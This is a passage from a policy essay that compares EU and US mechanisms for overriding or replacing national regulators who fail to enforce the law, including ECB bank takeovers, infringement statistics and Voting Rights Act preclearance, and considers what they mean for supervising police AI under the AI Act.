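Most of these mechanisms work only in cross-border cases, which is the bigger limitation. When a public body processes data, the law makes only its own country's authority responsible, so there is no lead authority for other countries' authorities to challenge. Police data comes under a separate directive, under which the Board can only advise.

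Whether the Board could intervene over a ministry's benefits software is a slightly more open question. The software comes under the general data protection law, and the urgency procedure for a regulator that fails to act doesn't expressly require a cross-border case, so another country's authority could try to use it. However, the surrounding rules exist to keep enforcement consistent between countries, so the ministry's government would have a good argument that the Board lacked jurisdiction.

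### Taking over supervision

Banking has the clearest example of a central body that can replace a national regulator. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, while national authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller ones. The ECB can take over supervision of any smaller bank "at any time" if it considers this necessary for consistently high standards. It must consult the national authority first, unless that authority requested the change. The ECB's internal supervisory board drafts the decision, which takes effect unless the Governing Council objects within a period of up to ten working days.

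Officials from the offending country sit on both bodies but can't veto the decision. The EU Court of Justice strengthened the ECB's position in 2019, in a case brought by a German regional bank. It held that supervising small banks is the ECB's task, which national authorities help carry out. When the ECB takes over a bank's supervision, it is therefore taking back work it had delegated. Under the AI Act, by contrast, supervising most systems is the member states' own task.

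In 2019 the ECB took over supervision of PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, at the request of Latvia's financial regulator. That August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The bank challenged the takeover in court and lost. The case shows that the procedure works when the national regulator wants to hand over supervision, but not what would happen if the regulator were protecting the bank.

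Such a takeover would probably succeed, because the ECB would need little help from the national regulator. It can demand data from the bank and send inspectors. It can also withdraw the licence of any bank in the system, however small, and a bank without a licence has to close.

This power is the EU's strongest for replacing a regulator, but it has never applied to Hungary or Poland, whose governments did most to weaken their regulators. It covers countries that use the euro and others that ask to join the system. Both countries kept their own currencies and stayed out, and they had ordinary economic reasons to do so.

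The newer Anti-Money Laundering Authority covers the whole EU. It opened in Frankfurt in mid-2025 and will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial firms from 2028. National supervisors will oversee the rest, but the Authority can step in when it has signs of serious, repeated or systematic breaches at one of those firms. It first asks the national supervisor to investigate or consider penalties, and the supervisor has only days to report what it will do. If the supervisor doesn't comply, the Authority can ask the Commission for permission to take over supervision of the firm temporarily.

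This trigger is well suited to dealing with forbearance because it only requires that the supervisor ignored a specific request. Nobody has to show that a minister interfered or guess whether the supervisor is captured or merely overworked. But nobody has used the power yet, and the Commission makes the final decision. It might hesitate in a dispute with an important government for the same reasons it hesitates over infringement procedures.

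### Keeping a regulator in office

When Hungary removed its data protection commissioner, the EU Court of Justice took 27 months to declare the removal unlawful and didn't reinstate him. A central bank governor has a much better remedy. The statute of the European System of Central Banks, which has the same rank as the EU treaties, lets a state dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job. The governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge the dismissal directly in the Court within two months.

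A Latvian criminal case tested this rule. In February 2018 the country's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him two days later but barred him from carrying out his duties. Rimšēvičs, who denied wrongdoing, and the ECB both sued. Latvia argued that he still held his post and that only Latvian courts could review the ban, because it was a temporary measure in a criminal case.

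In July 2018 an interim order required Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate for meetings of the Governing Council. The final judgment, in joined cases C-202/18 and C-238/18, came on 26 February 2019. The judges treated the ban as a removal from office, since a state could otherwise escape the rule by calling any removal temporary. They found that Latvia had given no evidence to justify the ban and annulled it, which the Court almost never does with a national measure. Rimšēvičs could return to work for the last ten months of his term.

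The annulment took about a year, less than half as long as the Hungarian judgment, and needed no cooperation from Latvia. It didn't depend on the Commission, because the official and his European colleagues could sue on their own. Latvia is a functioning democracy and accepted the ruling, so we don't know what a government like Orbán's would have done, though it would have had trouble pretending that the annulled decision was still valid.

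A rule against removing regulators can also help a regulator whom the state has good reason to remove. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery at first instance and sentenced him to six years in prison. The EU judges hadn't declared him innocent, though, and Latvia could have sent them its evidence but didn't.

In 2023 Donald Tusk's coalition in Poland wanted to bring the central bank governor, Adam Glapiński, who had been close to PiS, before a special tribunal. The statute also covers central banks outside the euro, and the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, made clear that the EU Court could review his suspension. As with Attila Péterfalvi in Hungary, a rule that protects regulators from a backsliding government also protects that government's appointees from the next government.

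Extending this remedy to data protection or AI regulators would be hard. The Court can normally annul only acts of EU bodies, and its power over national decisions about central bank governors is an exception that comes from the statute. An ordinary EU law probably couldn't create a second exception, so the treaties would have to change, which needs every government's agreement.

### When regulators judge each other

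The European Banking Authority is an EU agency whose main decision-making board consists of the heads of national bank supervisors. It can investigate whether a national authority has broken EU law, and has two months from the start of an investigation to issue a recommendation. The national authority then has ten working days to reply. If the national authority doesn't comply within a month, the Commission can issue a formal opinion. After that, the agency can in some cases give orders directly to the bank concerned.

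In the mid-2010s Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit was supposed to stop money laundering at Pilatus Bank, a small private bank. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia had reported on the bank's links to people close to the Maltese government, who denied wrongdoing. A car bomb killed her in October 2017. The Commission asked the European Banking Authority to look into Malta's supervision, and in July 2018 the authority found that the unit had failed to supervise the bank effectively. For example, the unit had raised serious concerns after an inspection and then closed the case without a penalty.

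The Commission considered Malta's first corrections inadequate and issued a formal opinion that November, its first use of this power. The ECB withdrew the bank's licence the same month. The process took about 13 months from the Commission's request to its opinion. By then American authorities had arrested the bank's chairman in an unrelated case, and his arrest did far more immediate damage to the bank than the agency's procedure.

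The second case was much larger. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's biggest bank, and much of it was suspicious. In February 2019 the agency opened a formal investigation into the Danish and Estonian supervisors. Its investigators drafted a recommendation that found breaches of EU law. On 16 April the board of national supervisors voted the draft down, and the agency closed the case. The Commission publicly criticised the outcome. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to pay over $2 billion to American and Danish authorities.

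Supervisors may have protected each other. The Danish and Estonian supervisors were members of the board, whereas the Maltese unit wasn't, because another Maltese body held the country's seat. Any supervisor who voted for the recommendation would also have made it easier to investigate their own authority later. The cases also differed on the merits, because Danske's suspicious payments had ended several years earlier and a recommendation could have corrected less than in Malta. Two votes are too few to show which difference mattered more.

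Neither Denmark nor Estonia was backsliding. A shared interest in not being the next target is enough for regulators to protect each other, even without a political alliance like the one between Orbán and PiS. The AI Board has a similar membership and cannot give orders. If the EU let it discipline national authorities, it would probably be more willing to discipline an unpopular outsider than a respected colleague.

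The designers of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority learned from this. A chair and five other full-time members, who hold no national jobs, make its decisions on individual firms. The national supervisors sit on a separate board.

### A prosecutor's office that governments could refuse

The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates crimes against the EU budget, such as fraud with EU funds and related corruption, and prosecutes them in national courts. National authorities must tell it about suspected cases, and it normally has five days to decide whether to take one over. Prosecutors based in each country run the investigations under the supervision of panels of prosecutors from several countries, and no minister can stop a case. The Office was handling more than 3,600 cases at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026).

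But governments could refuse to join. The Office started work in June 2021 without Hungary or Poland, and each joined only after a change of government, Poland in 2024 and Hungary in 2026. Sweden also stayed out until 2024, so refusing isn't proof of bad intentions. Hungary's refusal, though, kept the EU's prosecutors away from a government that the Commission was accusing of misusing EU money.

Members can also obstruct the Office. In 2021 Slovenia's government, under Janez Janša, cancelled the selection of the country's two delegated prosecutors, and the Office went without them for its first five months. Greece's constitution lets only parliament start a prosecution of ministers. When the Office found possible evidence against two former ministers in a farm subsidy scandal in 2025, it had to send the file to parliament. The governing majority there chose a parliamentary inquiry instead.

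Hungary's membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Office can't start work there until 20 days after EU governments appoint a Hungarian European Prosecutor from three candidates. No Hungarian was among the prosecutors who took their oath in Luxembourg on 26 November (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Recruitment for eleven Hungarian posts was still under way in the autumn. In *Tizenegy magyar európai ügyészt keresnek, akiket a kormány sem utasíthat*, Sereg (2026) expects investigations to begin in the spring.

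The Hungarian office will be a department of the national Chief Prosecutor's Office under a bill the justice ministry submitted in November. Fődi (2026) explains in *Már a jövő év elején felállhat az Európai Ügyészség Magyarországi Hivatala* that the chief prosecutor won't be able to instruct the office's ten delegated prosecutors in cases about EU funds. But the chief prosecutor will propose two of the five members of the panel that selects them, and the justice minister will propose a third. The delegated prosecutors will also keep their national duties. A future government could try to influence them through the panel or through their careers.

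Orbán's government gained less than it may seem by staying out of the Office, because the Office's jurisdiction in Hungary reaches back to June 2021. A new government may have to pay a late fine for its predecessor's conduct, but a prosecution targets the individual official. Someone who steered a contract to a friend in 2022 could still be prosecuted in 2027, when the party that protected them is in opposition.

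Hungary's entry also changed the Office's legal basis. Wahl explains that the regulation establishing the Office is now ordinary EU law, so any country that joins the EU will have to take part. Only Denmark and Ireland remain outside, under treaty opt-outs. Leaving would therefore probably be much harder for a later Hungarian government than staying out was for Orbán.

### Who can block each power

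| Power | Who decides | Time limit | Can the offending government block it? | Can its peers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission takes a competition case | Commission | None | No | No |
| Data Protection Board overrules an authority | National data protection authorities | Up to two and a half months, or two weeks if urgent | No, but its own public bodies are mostly exempt | Yes, by majority |
| ECB takes over a small bank | ECB | None | No, but it can stay outside the system if it doesn't use the euro | Yes, by majority |
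| Anti-Money Laundering Authority takes over a firm | Commission, at the Authority's request | Days for the supervisor to respond | No | No |
| EU Court restores a central bank governor | Judges | Two months to sue | No | No |
| Banking Authority finds a breach of law | National supervisors, then the Commission | Two months for a recommendation | No | Yes, as in the Danske case |
| Public Prosecutor's Office takes a fraud case | European prosecutors | Usually five days | Not a case, but it could refuse to join or delay appointments | No |

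No government can veto any of these steps in an individual case, but a government can decline beforehand to join a system, and EU lawmakers can limit what the system covers. Peers can block three of the seven steps, and there is a clear example of this for one of them. The table can't show the risk that the deciding body prefers to do nothing. The Commission decides on two of the seven steps and shares the decision on a third, and Sped-Pro's experience suggests that getting it to act can be the hardest part.

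The powers also differ in who can trigger them. An ousted governor can go straight to court. A company like Sped-Pro can complain to the Commission and sue if it rejects the complaint for bad reasons. A person whom a captured data protection authority ignores can sue that authority in the national courts but can't take the case to the Board, because only authorities can do that. The more directly a victim can start the procedure, the less it depends on whether officials in Brussels are willing to confront a government.

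### When the offender is a police force

Most of these powers work because the EU can act on a company. A bank that ignores the ECB, for example, can lose its licence and close within days. If a central AI regulator took over supervision of a police force's facial recognition system, it could not close the force, and if the interior ministry ignored its order, the EU would again have to sue the government, even though the captured national regulator had been replaced.

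Outside supervisors can also get information about banks more easily than about police forces. Banks regularly send the ECB detailed figures, and their payments leave records at other banks. A police force's search logs may exist only in one building, and the ministry that runs it may also decide who gets a security clearance. A replacement regulator would need a right to enter the building, staff who could read the logs, and some penalty for refusing them access.

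Governments would also have better legal arguments. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Europol, the EU's police agency, can operate in a country only with that country's agreement and can't use coercion. When the EU Court applies the treaties' chapters on criminal justice and police cooperation, it can't review whether national police operations are proportionate. The AI Act rests mostly on the treaties' single market and data protection provisions, so this last rule wouldn't directly stop a case about banned biometric identification. A government would still cite it, and some other governments would sympathise.

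Their sympathy matters because they would have to create the new power. Euro area countries gave the ECB its supervisory role during a crisis in which one country's failing banks threatened everyone else's. Germany has a direct interest in whether a Latvian bank is sound, but much less in whether the Hungarian police identify protesters. Germany's interior ministry also may not want outsiders inspecting German police systems.

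The EU has one power over a uniformed national service. If a country's failure to control its external border endangers the passport-free Schengen area, the other governments can act on a Commission proposal to order measures by Frontex, the EU's border agency, and require the country to cooperate. If the country refuses, Frontex can't simply take over the border. The main sanction is that other countries may bring back checks on their own borders with it. Governments accepted this power because uncontrolled borders affect them all, but they have never used it.

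Protecting the regulator's head from removal seems the easiest of the powers in the table to apply to police AI, though perhaps the hardest to enact. Judges can decide whether a removal was lawful without seeing any police files, and everyone can see whether the official is back at work. This protection wouldn't help where the government chose a loyal head in the first place. The Data Protection Board's power to order a wider investigation would also be useful if it covered the police, but the same national authority would have to carry out the order and might do it badly.

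The duty in the Sped-Pro judgment is of little use here because it applies when the Commission and a national authority could both take a case, and under the AI Act the Commission can't take over supervision of a police force's own system. The duty might matter for the companies that sell software to the police, since the AI Office has its own powers over them.

The Public Prosecutor's Office could investigate how some police AI was bought if EU funds helped pay for it. If an interior ministry uses EU funds to buy surveillance software from a friendly supplier at twice the market price, that may be fraud, and prosecutors can seize contracts and emails without asking the AI regulator. They would be investigating the price, but the documents could also reveal a good deal about the surveillance. A ministry that used only national money would avoid this risk.

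Outside inspectors already enter police stations. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee can visit any place in its member countries where the authorities hold people against their will, and has been making such visits for more than 30 years. It must notify the government first, but it doesn't need permission for each visit and can speak to detainees in private. It can't order anything, and its reports normally stay confidential until the government agrees to publish them. If a government refuses to cooperate or improve matters, the committee can issue a public statement, as it has about Bulgaria, Greece and Belgium. All EU members have accepted these inspections of police cells, which makes it harder to argue that inspecting a police server would be an unthinkable intrusion.

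## Statistics on enforcement and natural experiments from the United States

The disputes with Hungary and Poland are too unusual to show how readily the Commission generally takes governments to court. Counts of all infringement procedures are a better measure, and they show a long fall in enforcement against most member states. Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because every member state has the same Commission, so there is no comparison group. The United States had one, because for almost 50 years federal law required some places, but not others, to get permission before changing their voting rules.

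### Two decades of falling enforcement

*Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) counts the letters that open infringement procedures and the referrals to the Court from 1978 onwards. Letters rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell by 67% to 643 in 2018. Referrals rose from 15 to 259, then fell by 87%, which matches the later low of 34 in 2016.

Both percentages start from a peak, which makes the fall look steeper. Ten countries joined the EU in 2004 and had to report how they had put many directives into national law. A missed report triggers a letter almost automatically, so the 2004 total was probably inflated. But a fall this large in a growing union still needs an explanation.

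Kelemen and Pavone, whose interviews Scheppele relied on, attribute the fall to the Commission's forbearance in return for governments' support. They adapted the idea from the political scientist Alisha Holland, who studied politicians who leave a law unenforced because enforcing it would lose them votes. The Commission needs governments' backing for its legislation rather than votes from the public.

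The evidence for this motive comes from 24 interviews, 17 of them with Commission insiders. José Manuel Barroso became Commission president in November 2004 and found that prime ministers used summit meetings to complain about cases against their countries. Officials recalled that he brought a pilot's case full of infringement briefings to these meetings. He often hadn't known about the cases, because civil servants and the Commission's Legal Service handled most of them.

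Barroso and Catherine Day, whom he appointed as the Commission's top civil servant in 2005, brought these decisions under political control. They stopped new infringement decisions in the month before each summit. From 2008, a procedure called EU Pilot required officials to hold a confidential dialogue with the government, without the complainants, before opening most cases. Officials needed their commissioner's approval even to start this dialogue, and they could close a file without asking the Legal Service.

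Staff prepared fewer cases because they might spend six months on one and then learn that it was politically inconvenient. Governments were delighted with EU Pilot, and around the end of 2016 their ambassadors sent the Commission a joint letter praising it. One former official said governments liked it so much "because they get off the hook".

The next president, Jean-Claude Juncker, made EU Pilot optional because it also delayed cases he wanted to bring. The number of cases the Commission chooses to bring recovered only partly. This suggests that even a more determined Commission may not be able to resume enforcement quickly, because by then it may have lost the habit and many of the prepared files.

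Some of the most damning quotations in the interviews come from lawyers who lost influence under Barroso and so had reason to describe his reforms harshly. But Kelemen and Pavone also spoke to people who had favoured the reforms, who described much the same motive in kinder words.

In Kelemen's earlier theory of an authoritarian equilibrium, party allies protect a backsliding government. These interviews suggest that forbearance extends beyond governments with such allies, since even officials who disliked the new policy denied that it favoured the centre-right and said it applied to everyone. A government that captures its AI regulator may therefore benefit from forbearance even if it has no party allies in Brussels.

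### Were there simply fewer laws to enforce?

*What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (Hofmann, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the fall in court referrals. The EU has been passing fewer directives, which are laws that each state must turn into national law by a deadline, and missed deadlines used to produce most referrals. Across Commission terms since about 1990, the number of new directives accounts for about 75% of the variation in referrals, or 65% when the automatic cases over missed deadlines are left out.

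The approximate figures from Hofmann's charts show the pattern.

| Commission | New directives | Referrals for missed deadlines | Other referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodi, 1999–2004 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| Barroso I, 2004–2009 | 300 | 630 | 570 |
| Barroso II, 2009–2014 | 100 | 140 | 280 |
| Juncker, 2014–2019 | 150 | 70 | 190 |
| Von der Leyen I, 2019–2024 | 100 | 90 | 140 |

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it appears to rest on eight Commission terms, one of them much shorter than the rest, and a short term produces less of everything. Kelemen and Pavone had found no such link, but they multiplied the number of new laws by the number of member states, whereas Hofmann counted directives alone.

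Fewer directives probably explain much of the fall in automatic cases. But the Commission also almost stopped bringing cases based on the EU treaties, which hardly changed, and it didn't use the time it saved to enforce older laws. The fall in directives can't explain either of these, and they look more like a choice by the Commission.

The table also shows that referrals didn't fall until Barroso's second term, which complicates the story about him. Some of the delay arises because a referral usually follows the first letter by about two years. By then EU Pilot was running, the financial crisis had begun and the supply of directives was shrinking, so the dates alone can't separate the three causes. EU Pilot began with 15 countries and included all 27 by 2012, so comparing early and late joiners could help, although governments that volunteered early may have differed from the others anyway.

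### Crises, compliance and private lawsuits

Crises can't explain why letters began to fall, because the decline started several years before the financial crisis, but they may have kept enforcement low later. Waters (2023), in *The EU Commission*, finds that the Commission demands less compliance as hostility to the EU grows, partly because its reputation suffers when a government openly refuses to obey. This is similar to forbearance, except that the Commission is protecting its reputation as well as its legislation.

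Better behaviour by governments is the least convincing explanation, because complaints to the Commission reached record levels after 2004, as did questions about EU law that national courts sent to the EU Court. The Commission has also said that it now concentrates on the most important breaches. If so, the Court should have assigned more of the Commission's cases to larger panels of judges, which hear the more important ones, but Kelemen and Pavone found no such change. The Commission did not become more selective about cases it could win either, since it won about 90% both before and after 2004.

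Another possibility is that private lawsuits replaced the Commission's. Hofmann argued in earlier work that the Commission encouraged people and companies to enforce EU law in national courts, which can refer questions to the EU Court. Before 2004, though, the numbers of private and Commission cases had risen together. Private enforcement is a reasonable substitute in a country with independent judges, but it fails where the government has packed the courts, which are the same places where captured regulators fail.

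### What the figures mean for the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, and the Commission seldom goes to court over regulations. Hofmann counted 219 decisions to refer cases based on regulations to court between 1978 and November 2024, fewer than five a year across all policy fields. In 2023 the Commission acknowledged that some of its departments rely almost entirely on complaints to find problems with regulations. A government that shields its own AI would therefore face little risk of action by the Commission unless somebody outside the regulator complained.

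Nearly all the fall in cases the Commission chose to bring was in cases against the 15 countries that were members before 2004. Barroso's first Commission decided to refer Italy 92 times, and von der Leyen's first Commission did so ten times. Referrals of newer members stayed roughly level. At least by this measure, Hungary and Poland were therefore not the main beneficiaries of the decline.

Which cases the Commission avoids matters more than the total. According to Hofmann's review of other research, the Commission is less likely to act when a government strongly objects. In one of these studies, Sivaram Cheruvu (2022) found that it also delays cases when it expects a government to lose the next election. That would fit its inaction over Hungary's facial recognition rules in the year before Orbán's defeat, though one case doesn't confirm the pattern. Waiting can be sensible if a new government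 will repair the law anyway, but it is a poor strategy when the AI in question could affect the election.

### Has the Commission changed course?

The number of new cases stayed low until recently and then jumped.

| Period | New procedures |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,952 |
| 2018 | 643 |
| 2023 | 528 |
| 2024 | 567 |
| 2025 | 552 |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 874 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), a resolution that criticises the Commission's reluctance to go to court. The 2025 total comes from Bonini's *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* (2026). The 71 referrals in 2025 were twice as many as in 2016 but about a quarter of the 2004 number.

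The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) gives the latest figure. The last two rows overlap by five months, so the recent rise is sharper than it looks. The Commission opened 373 cases in the first seven months of 2025 and, if it counted cases the same way each time, about 695 in the same months of 2026.

Much of this may be routine. Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News* describes the Commission sending letters to 21 countries for missing the deadline on one directive and to 23 for missing the deadline on another, a total of 44 cases. Such cases carry little political risk for the Commission, since the government can't deny that it missed the deadline and many others missed it too. A better sign of change would be more cases in which the facts are disputed and the government is likely to resist.

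The Commission defends its approach by arguing that talking to governments works faster than suing them. In the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), von der Leyen writes that 95% of cases ended before a referral. The Commission also opened 332 EU Pilot-type dialogues in the year to July 2026 and resolved 74% of those it counts. These rates are hard to interpret because outsiders can't see whether the government changed its conduct or the Commission accepted a weak answer. For example, a benefits ministry could end a dialogue by promising to review its software, then keep using the software.

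The Commission's enforcement is also getting harder to check. The Commission published no annual monitoring report for 2024, ending a practice begun in 1983, although it has since started a new series of reports. On 3 December 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles complaints about infringements, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026). She can criticise the Commission but can't make it sue anyone.

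### Whether the Court or the Commission moved first

The EU Court greatly strengthened the protection of judges during the conflicts with Hungary and Poland. In *Follow the Leader*, Manriquez and Pavone asked whether the Commission had led this change. They collected 96 rule-of-law cases since 2010 and used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's arguments in each. They then identified 29 legal innovations, such as a new use of a treaty article, and checked whether the Commission had proposed each one before the Court adopted it.

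| Type of innovation | Number | Proposed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| New legal basis | 14 | 35% |
| New legal principle | 6 | 50% |
| First use of either to enforce the law | 9 | 78% |
| All | 29 | 52% |

Manriquez and Pavone conclude that the Commission mostly followed the Court. The figures seem slightly more favorable to the Commission, since it proposed about half of the innovations and most of the enforcement. But it made most of its proposals from 2016 to 2018, when Frans Timmermans was in charge of the rule of law. Hungary and Poland later helped to block his bid to become Commission president, and other commissioners almost certainly noticed.

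Most of the 96 cases came from national courts. This matters for AI because a Hungarian judge hearing an appeal against a fine could ask the EU Court whether the police's use of facial recognition was legal, without the Commission having to act. The police could prevent this by never issuing the fine, as happened after the Pride march in Budapest.

### Permission before a change takes effect

Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, ordinary lawsuits had failed to stop Southern officials from keeping Black citizens from voting. When a federal court struck down one rule, officials replaced it with another, and the litigation started again. Section 5 of the Act required covered states and counties to get approval from the US attorney general or a federal court in Washington before applying any new voting rule, even for a change as small as moving a polling station. This requirement is known as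 preclearance.

The jurisdiction had to show that the change was not discriminatory in purpose or effect. The attorney general normally had 60 days to object, and without an objection the change could go ahead. Section 4 contained the formula for which jurisdictions were covered. The original formula covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered or had voted in that year's presidential election. Congress extended the formula in 1970 and 1975.

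This gave researchers covered and uncovered places to compare. They couldn't just compare turnout levels, because Congress had picked places where turnout was low. Most instead use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in turnout. Suppose turnout rises from 48% to 55% in a covered county and from 56% to 58% in an uncovered one. The covered county gained seven points, but two of them probably reflect something that happened everywhere, such as an exciting election, so the estimated effect is five points. The method assumes that turnout in both counties would have followed the same trend if the law hadn't changed. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the change, but not whether they would have kept matching without it.

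North Carolina suits a natural experiment because the Voting Rights Act's 1965 coverage formula applied to only 40 of its 100 counties. Adriane Fresh (2018), in *The Effect of the Voting Rights Act on Enfranchisement*, estimated that coverage raised Black registration there by 14 to 19 percentage points. But besides requiring preclearance, coverage suspended literacy tests and allowed the federal government to send officials to register voters. Much of the gain must have come from ending the tests, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of preclearance.

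Desmond Ang's *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of preclearance by studying the 1975 extension of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had by then banned literacy tests nationwide, so preclearance was a larger part of what changed. The extension covered places where many citizens belonged to a language minority, elections were held only in English, and participation had been low in 1972. Ang found that coverage raised turnout by four to eight percentage points in the long run, mainly because more minority citizens voted.

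He also found a backlash in the newly covered places, where support for the Democratic Party dropped sharply. Surveys and newspapers from the time pointed to resentment among racially conservative white voters. Oversight can work and still help politicians who campaign against it. Orbán used the EU's daily fines over asylum in a similar way.

### What happened when preclearance ended

In June 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it relied on decades-old data and no longer matched current conditions. He noted that the attorney general had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade but only 0.16% in the decade before Congress last renewed the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, writing that discarding a law because it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in the rain because you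 weren't getting wet.

The dispute over that 0.16% applies to any system of prior approval. A low refusal rate can mean either that officials no longer want to make bad rules or that they don't submit rules they expect to be refused, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Removing the system can show which is true, because bad rules should return if officials were only holding them back.

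Within hours of the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in Shelby County v. Holder, Texas announced that it would enforce a strict voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve in 2012. North Carolina's legislature expanded a voter identification bill to cut early voting and end same-day registration, and the governor signed it that August. A federal appeals court struck down the main provisions in July 2016 because they targeted Black voters, but parts of the law had already applied in the 2014 elections. The lawsuit took almost three years, only slightly less than a typical EU judgment against Hungary or Poland.

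Officials also removed more people from the electoral rolls. Catalina Feder and Michael Miller (2020), in *Voter Purges After Shelby*, estimated that the ruling raised removal rates in formerly covered places by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points compared with elsewhere. Some of these people had moved or died, so the rise isn't a count of wrongful removals.

The effect on turnout is much less clear. Kyle Raze (2022), in *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout*, found no sign that the ruling had widened the gap between Black and white turnout. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White, in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, found no general drop in minority registration or turnout in the first elections afterward. But Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange (2024), in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout*, found that by 2022 the gap between white and nonwhite voters had grown almost twice as fast in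 formerly covered places as in similar places elsewhere. Morris and Grange work for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, but their study uses far more data than the other two, including close to a billion voter records.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. Campaigners registered and mobilised minority voters in response to the new laws, which could have hidden an early effect on turnout. Other federal laws still applied. The most publicised laws may also matter less than either side believes. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, found no significant effect of identification laws on registration or turnout, overall or for any racial group. On the evidence so far, ending preclearance clearly changed what officials did, and it probably widened racial gaps in turnout modestly over several elections.

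Turnout also doesn't measure all the harms preclearance was meant to prevent. A state can let everyone vote but draw its districts so that a minority rarely elects the candidates it prefers, and studies that look only at turnout would not detect this.

Section 5 is still law, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere. The House of Representatives passed a new formula in 2021, but it failed in the Senate, and Congress has enacted none since. Federal judges can still impose preclearance on a jurisdiction that has intentionally discriminated, but they rarely do. New York and Connecticut have created their own preclearance requirements for local governments. Elsewhere, voters mostly have to sue after a rule changes, usually under Section 2 of the Act. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, opponents have challenged the use of even that section in drawing districts.

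### Taking a programme away from a state

Federal environmental and workplace safety laws let states run their own programmes if they meet federal standards. If a state falls short, the federal agency can withdraw its approval and take over. This power looks stronger than preclearance, and it lets the agency replace a whole regulator rather than step in on a single case.

Federal agencies hardly ever use their power to take enforcement programmes away from states. Almost every state issues permits under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution. Environmental groups have filed dozens of petitions asking the EPA to take away a state's permit programme, but it has apparently never done so against a state's will. About half the states run their own workplace safety programmes for private employers, supervised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA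 doesn't appear to have completed a forced withdrawal either.

Cost is one reason for federal agencies not to take over state programmes. When Idaho's legislature stopped funding its air pollution programme in 1981, the EPA had to run it for a time, at several times what it had cost the state. An agency that withdraws approval needs inspectors, offices and local knowledge straight away, and it usually has no budget for them. States know this, so a governor who wants to stop paying for a programme may even welcome a takeover. In 1987 California's governor, George Deukmejian, cut the state's funding for private-sector workplace inspections and left them to OSHA. Voters restored the state programme by referendum the next year.

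OSHA's threats to withdraw approval of state workplace safety programs have worked better than the record of withdrawals implies. In September 1991, a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, many of them trapped behind locked doors. The state had never inspected the plant. OSHA sent its own inspectors to work alongside the state's and threatened to withdraw approval. North Carolina then hired many more inspectors and rewrote its rules. In 2022, OSHA proposed revoking Arizona's final approval because the state had been slow to adopt federal standards. It dropped the proposal the next year after Arizona made changes.

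Federal takeovers of state enforcement are rare, but in 1984 the Office of Surface Mining took over much of the enforcement of mining rules in Tennessee and Oklahoma after finding the states' own work inadequate. Tennessee then repealed its programme, and the federal government regulated its coal mines directly for decades. There were few enough mines for a federal office to inspect. An AI regulator that had to replace a national authority might similarly manage a dozen police systems, but probably not all the AI used by a country's hospitals, schools and employers.

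Preclearance was used constantly and withdrawal almost never, mainly because federal inaction had different effects. A covered county couldn't use a new voting rule until it had submitted it, so the county had to start the process and supply the evidence. A failing state pollution programme continues until a federal official gathers enough evidence to stop it, and trying to do so is expensive and unpopular. The Commission is in the same position when it considers an infringement procedure. The contrast is not complete, because a voting change could take effect if the attorney general didn't respond within 60 days, so preclearance still depended on federal staff reading the submissions.

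### How much states differ within one federation

*Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Jacob Grumbach, 2023) measures how democratic each American state was from 2000 to 2018. Its State Democracy Index combines 51 indicators, such as how long people wait to vote, how easily they can register and whether district boundaries turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. A statistical model gives more weight to indicators that tend to move together.

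US states' democracy scores diverged widely even though the states share a federal constitution. North Carolina and Wisconsin fell from respectable scores to some of the lowest in the country, and most of the drop came after Republicans won control of both states' legislatures in the 2010 elections. Grumbach compared states before and after the party in control changed and found that Republican control sharply lowered scores, whereas close party competition, polarisation and population change had little effect.

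The choice of indicators is open to dispute. The index counts an identification requirement against a state, but a Republican legislator would object that the requirement protects elections. The index also weights district boundaries heavily, and states mostly redraw them once a decade, so a state can drop suddenly because of one map. Because the index measures elections, it can't show whether a state's regulators became less independent at the same time.

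Its most useful result for oversight concerns geography. Wisconsin as a whole was never subject to preclearance, and neither were most of North Carolina's counties, because the formula was based on the problems of the 1960s and 1970s. Roberts was right that the formula was out of date, but it missed new offenders as well as covering reformed ones. An EU formula based on past conduct would probably have missed Hungary in 2005, when the country was seen as one of the more successful new democracies.

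### What voting rules can't tell us about AI

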